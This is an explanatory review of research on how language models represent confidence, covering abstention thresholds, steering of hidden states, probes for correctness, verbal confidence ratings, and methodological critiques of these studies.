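1. The model chose an answer and could not abstain. The researchers recorded the probability of its choice, after rescaling the probabilities to match accuracy on 1,000 other questions. In a separate run, they showed the model its answer and asked for a verbal rating on a ten-step scale.
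2. The model answered the same questions, now with a fifth option for abstaining.
3. The researchers steered the hidden states of one model, Gemma 3 27B, as it did the second task.
4. The prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%.

The paper reports results for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. It leaves out Llama 3.1 70B because that model abstained on only 4% of the questions, so the findings apply to models that abstain reasonably often.

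In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Each 0.1 increase in its answer probability from the first phase predicted a drop of about 12 percentage points in its chance of abstaining. The standardised effect of this probability was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its topic or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia.

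To estimate the confidence at which GPT-4o switches from abstaining to answering, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic curve. In its simplest form, with $C$ for confidence,

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C),$$

and the model is equally likely to do either at $C = -\beta_0/\beta_C$. They put this point at about 77%, using a version that also accounts for difficulty. The coefficients they list for confidence alone (2.746 and −4.871) put it at 56%, so the threshold is uncertain even if the trend is clear. Confidence alone also leaves most of the variation in abstention unexplained (pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.106).

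The fourth phase suggests that models follow an explicit threshold only roughly. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was

$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6,$$

with both quantities in percent. At 80% confidence this gives 46%. A calibrated model that followed the instruction exactly would keep answering until the threshold reached 80%. Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction. The researchers therefore tried 20 rewordings and used the one with which it always abstained at a threshold of 100%. Whether confidence affects abstention evidently depends on the prompt.

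### Steering Gemma's confidence

For the steering experiment, the researchers collected hidden states from 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25 of them, the best answer was far more probable than abstaining. On the other 25, the margin was small. Subtracting the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first gave a vector $v$, which they scaled to 3% of the usual size of a hidden state. They then added a multiple of it at one layer:

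$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v.$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ ranged from −2 to 2, so the largest push was 6% of the hidden state's size.

| Gemma 3 27B on 500 new questions | Strongest push to low confidence | Strongest push to high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy when it answers | 59.2% | 53.7% |

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. Steering along the vector in one direction raised this rate, and steering in the other direction lowered it. An intervention that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to do both, so this is good evidence that the vector affects abstention. It is less clear whether the vector represents confidence or a general inclination to abstain.

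Kumaran and colleagues tried to settle this with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes it might have taken. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining towards the answers, and 26% to a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given confidence. They measured the shift in confidence as

$$M = \Delta \max_{i \le 4} C_i \;-\; \Delta C_5,$$

where $C_1$ to $C_4$ are the probabilities of the answers, $C_5$ is the probability of abstaining, and $\Delta$ is the change from the unsteered run.

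The 67% is less informative than it looks. Gemma always gave its most probable option in this experiment, so it abstained exactly when $C_5$ exceeded each of the other four probabilities. $M$ therefore measures the change in the margin that decides the outcome. A vector that only made option 5 more probable would also appear to work through "confidence".

The steering vector has a milder form of this problem, because the margin used to select the questions includes the probability of abstaining. But Gemma had answered all 50 questions, and the two groups of questions differed more in the probability of the best answer (0.64 versus 0.29) than in the probability of abstaining (0.12 versus 0.27). A cleaner test would derive the vector from the first phase, when abstaining wasn't an option, and apply it in the second. The researchers derived it from the second phase because a steering vector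 should come from the setting where it will be used.

### How a signal can drive behaviour without being accurate

Gemma's hidden states contained little information about whether its answers would be right. A probe at the last token before the answer predicted correctness with a peak AUROC of 0.59. The answer probability did about as well, at 0.62, although the study also reports 0.81 for Gemma's confidence on the calibration questions.

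The researchers then used the part of the probe's score that neither answer probability nor verbal confidence could explain to predict abstention. The AUROC was 0.51, no better than guessing. So Gemma's abstentions didn't seem to depend on extra information about its mistakes, or at least none that the probe could detect.

The result concerns only the correctness probe. The hidden states as a whole still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers controlled for both confidence measures. Controlling for difficulty, topic and availability of relevant text lowered this only to 0.75. The hidden states thus contain other information that correlates with abstention and that nobody has identified.

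A signal can control a model's behaviour even if it tracks the truth poorly. In an invented example, a model gets 60 of 100 questions right when it has to answer. An internal signal is high for 42 of the 60 right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones, and the model answers only when the signal is high. The signal completely determines whether the model answers, so reversing it would always reverse that decision. But its AUROC for correctness is only 0.60, and abstaining raises accuracy on the questions the model answers only from 60% to 68%. GPT-4o's improvement from 63.7% to 69.1% was similarly small.

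In the same study, verbal confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than answer probability did, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. But in all four models it helped to predict abstention even after accounting for answer probability. The researchers didn't intervene on verbal confidence in this analysis, so the results don't show whether verbal confidence influences abstention or the two share a cause.

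A spurious correlation can do more harm when a model's confidence controls its behaviour. If a model abstains only when its confidence is low, and a surname raises that confidence to 0.91, the model will answer. It will keep answering in a population where the surname is uninformative, unless the change of population also lowers its confidence.

### How a verbal rating comes about

A companion study, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), traces how a verbal confidence rating forms inside the network. It considers whether a model works out its confidence only when prompted for it, or does so while processing the answer and stores the result.

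The experiments mainly tested Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Each prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer, and a final colon, after which the model would give its rating. A language model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at the line break can't depend on the instructions that follow. If changing that state affects the rating, the model must have represented something relevant to the rating before it read the instructions.

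| Intervention | At the line break | At the final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steer towards high or low confidence | Rating rises or falls, most in layers 21–25 | Same effect, most in layers 30–35 |
| Corrupt the answer, then restore one hidden state | Rating partly recovers, peaking at layer 25 | Rating recovers almost fully, after layer 30 |
| Replace the state with an average one | Partial disruption, peaking at layer 25 | Partial disruption, rising after layer 30 |
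| Swap in the state from another question | Rating moves towards the other question's confidence, peaking at layer 26 | Same effect in later layers |

None of these interventions had much effect at the token after the line break. The effects appeared in earlier layers at the line break than at the colon, as one would expect if the model stores the signal at the line break and retrieves it at the colon.

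In the swaps, inserting the line-break state from a low-confidence question lowered a high rating, and the reverse swap raised a low one. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence controlled for the disruption that comes from mixing any two questions. These results count against the possibility that the line break carries only a description of the answer, because the inserted state would then disrupt the rating in much the same way whether it came from a high-confidence or a low-confidence question.

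Kumaran and colleagues also blocked some tokens from using information from others. Blocking the final colon from using the question and answer changed the first token of the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than blocking it from using an irrelevant token. Blocking it from using the line break changed the first token in about 21% of cases with a short prompt, but had no effect with the original prompt, perhaps because the signal could travel through the hundred or more tokens between the line break and the colon.

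The patching and swapping results make a stronger case for causation than steering alone, because several interventions implicate the line break. The researchers found that it plays a similar role in Qwen 2.5 7B and in the reasoning model Magistral Small. They don't claim to have found the only route, since restoring the line break brought back only part of the original rating.

The stored signal is more than a copy of the answer probability. Six measures derived from the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in verbal ratings, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. The ratings were still worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Probes could also predict correctness at positions where steering and patching had no effect, so a probe's success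 doesn't show that the signal it detects influences behaviour.

### Do verbal ratings follow the accuracy signal?

A model might contain accurate information about its chances of success and still state its confidence inaccurately. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly over 50 attempts and another to predict the confidence it states. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two probes' directions had a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer.

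As with Cohen and colleagues' probes, a near-zero cosine is weak evidence that the signals are separate, so Miao and Ungar also compared ten-dimensional sets of directions for accuracy and confidence. The average angle between the sets was 76.0° to 79.6°, close to the 79.1° expected for random sets, which is better evidence that the model encodes the two separately. But readings along perpendicular directions can still be correlated across questions, just as people's heights and weights are correlated even when plotted on perpendicular axes.

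Researchers steered verbal confidence using prompts that asked a model only to rate its chance of solving a problem. Llama-3.1-8B's average rating on mathematics problems was 45% without steering, 18% with the strongest negative steering and 86% with the strongest positive steering. A steering vector derived from mathematics questions also changed ratings on other kinds of question, and vectors from base models worked on instruction-tuned versions. When a model had to rate and solve a problem in the same response, stronger steering also lowered its accuracy.

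Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose how strongly to steer the model on each question, so that its confidence rating would match the probe's predicted chance of a correct answer.

| Model, on mathematics problems | ECE of ordinary ratings | ECE of steered ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The researchers describe the improvement as four- to sevenfold, though these figures give a range of 3.4 to 10.6. They created the link between accuracy and rating themselves, by training the probe on known results and using its prediction to steer the model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model uses its accuracy signal when it gives a rating. One could test that by steering along the accuracy direction and seeing whether the rating changes.

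Verbal and internal confidence also disagree in other models. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 open models on ten tasks. On the eight classification tasks, the correlation between verbal confidence and answer probability across individual questions averaged only 0.135. Averaging each model's confidence over a whole task first raised the correlation to 0.48, so the task-level figure overstates how well the two agree on a particular question.

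Part of the explanation is that verbal ratings often bunch near the top of the scale. If a model rates almost every answer 8 or 10, its ratings can't separate good answers from bad ones. Instruction-tuned models' ratings had a higher average expected calibration error than base models' ratings (0.287 versus 0.191). Attitude cues in the prompt could inflate ratings without bringing them closer to the answer probabilities.

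Agreement between the two measures of confidence wouldn't prove that either is right. On a task about humorous misspellings of names, Zhang and colleagues found relatively good agreement but low accuracy. They suggest that confidence may have followed how familiar a name looked. Their results are purely correlational, so they can't show whether one form of confidence affects the other.

### Beliefs inferred from behaviour

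Verbal confidence looks more useful when compared with what capable models do. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 outputs, some of which were probability judgements and others decisions.

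Some of the prompts described equivalent choices in different terms. Acting when the probability exceeds one third is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to accepting a bet at 2:1 odds. A model with a coherent belief should respond similarly to all three versions.

Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number $z$ between 0 and 1 for each case and interpreted it as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed

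$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{yes} \mid z) = a + b\,\operatorname{logit}(z),$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each kind of decision. If $b$ is large, the model switches abruptly from "no" to "yes" as $z$ passes a threshold. They inferred $z$ from the probability judgements and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. Weaker models behaved much less consistently. Verbal probabilities measured $z$ fairly well, especially in the capable models.

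This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, who compared verbal ratings with token probabilities, not with decisions. A rating can predict what a model will do even if it poorly reflects the model's answer probability.

However, Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from outputs and didn't intervene on hidden states, so $z$ may not correspond to any single signal inside the model. A patient's age and medical history might lead the model to state a high probability and, separately, to recommend testing, so that the two agree without either causing the other. Consistency also doesn't imply soundness, because a model that judged every patient by the same spurious cue could still produce probabilities and decisions that fit the equation perfectly.

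### Where the network sets its confidence

An older finding suggests that a model can change its confidence without changing its answer. Stolfo and colleagues (2024), as cited by Kumaran and colleagues, identified "entropy neurons" in the last MLP that adjust confidence by changing the scale of the normalisation step before the output. This step divides the hidden state by its size, so a neuron that makes the state larger can shrink the scores of all the tokens together.

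Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The model turns these into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a neuron halves the scores, the probabilities become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The tokens stay in the same order, but the model is less confident in the first one. Kniazev and Fijalkow's Sudoku neurons also leave the order of the digits in a cell unchanged.

Entropy neurons control how sharp the probabilities are, which is different from identifying the answers that deserve high confidence. Information about correctness seems to be more widely distributed. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features in the hidden states. Removing any single one had a negligible effect, but a probe that combined many dimensions could predict correctness.

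This fits Cho and colleagues' finding that no single feature explained much of the variation in correctness, and it adds evidence from an intervention. But removing one feature is a weak test if others carry the same information. In the reasoning model Magistral, for example, patching and swapping located a confidence signal at the line break, but replacing that one state with an average had little visible effect because other tokens in the model's reasoning also carried the signal.

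CORAL also includes a method called steering, which adjusts the model's output probabilities and leaves its hidden states unchanged. For each option in a multiple-choice question, a probe estimates the difference between the ideal probability (1 for the right option and 0 for the others) and the model's, and the method adds this estimate to the model's probability, then rescales the results. On four benchmarks that Miao and colleagues hadn't used for training, accuracy improved by 14% and ECE by 49% on average. This agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that output probabilities leave out some of what the hidden states contain. But since the correction comes after the model has produced its probabilities, the improvement doesn't show that the model itself uses this information.

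### Does steering create unnatural states?

Steering adds a vector the experimenter built, so it could put a network into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. The resulting behaviour might then reveal little about how the model normally works. Abassy and colleagues' results for strikingness support this worry, because steering changed the ratings but realistic swaps hardly did.

The abstention results are less open to the objection that the pushes are unnatural, because the pushes were smaller. In that study, Kumaran and colleagues pushed by at most 6% of the hidden state's usual size. The strongest pushes in Miao and Ungar's tables are 75%, and their calibration method searched over pushes of up to twice the usual size. A small push can still be unnatural, though, if it goes in an unusual direction.

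The study of verbal ratings provides more direct evidence against general disruption as the explanation. Kumaran and colleagues found that their interventions changed the hidden states by an amount within the normal variation between pairs of questions. The changes were about as large at the token after the line break, where the interventions had no effect on the rating. General disruption would be expected to affect the rating at both tokens.

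That is a good answer to the objection that steering disrupts the model generally, but it doesn't fully establish that the altered states are natural. Two ordinary hidden states can be far apart in a space with thousands of dimensions. A steered state could be no farther from an ordinary state than two ordinary states are from each other, and still lie in a direction that real text never produces.

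Swaps are more convincing in this respect because the inserted state comes from a real question. The combination is still artificial because the line break carries a signal from one question while the surrounding tokens belong to another. When a state is replaced with an average, the average may not resemble any individual state. The abstention study's fourth phase avoids the problem by changing only the prompt, but this alters the threshold for abstaining rather than the model's confidence.

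### Does the mechanism behind an answer affect confidence?

An experimenter could test whether the mechanism that produces an answer affects the model's confidence in it. For example, when asking where Astrid Lindgren was born, the experimenter could disable the model's recall of the fact, check that it still answers "Sweden" because of how her name sounds, and measure whether it has become less confident. None of the studies of abstention or verbal ratings did this.

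Saynova and colleagues partly addressed this question by showing that blocking access to the subject lowered the probability of recalled answers far more than that of heuristic ones. But the two groups involved different people and answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would assign different probabilities to the same answer depending on how it was reached. Huang and colleagues' mechanism-based predictions don't show this either, because the researchers did the checking from outside the model.

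Some evidence suggests that verbal ratings don't depend strongly on how the model produced the answer. Kumaran and colleagues steered, patched and averaged the hidden state just before the answer, from which Gemma produces the answer's first token. None of this noticeably changed the rating. They conclude that the rating is mainly an assessment of how well the finished answer fits the question. If that is right, a recalled "Sweden" and a guessed "Sweden" might get similar ratings.

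The mechanism could still leave traces elsewhere. Saynova and colleagues found that recall depends on processing at the name, well before the token that Kumaran and colleagues altered. The line break gathers information from the answer, whose hidden states can include information from the name.

The closest to a positive result so far is the Sudoku model, in which neurons for forced placements raise the model's confidence in those placements. Nobody has yet found an equivalent in a large language model that distinguishes remembering a person's birthplace from guessing it from their surname.
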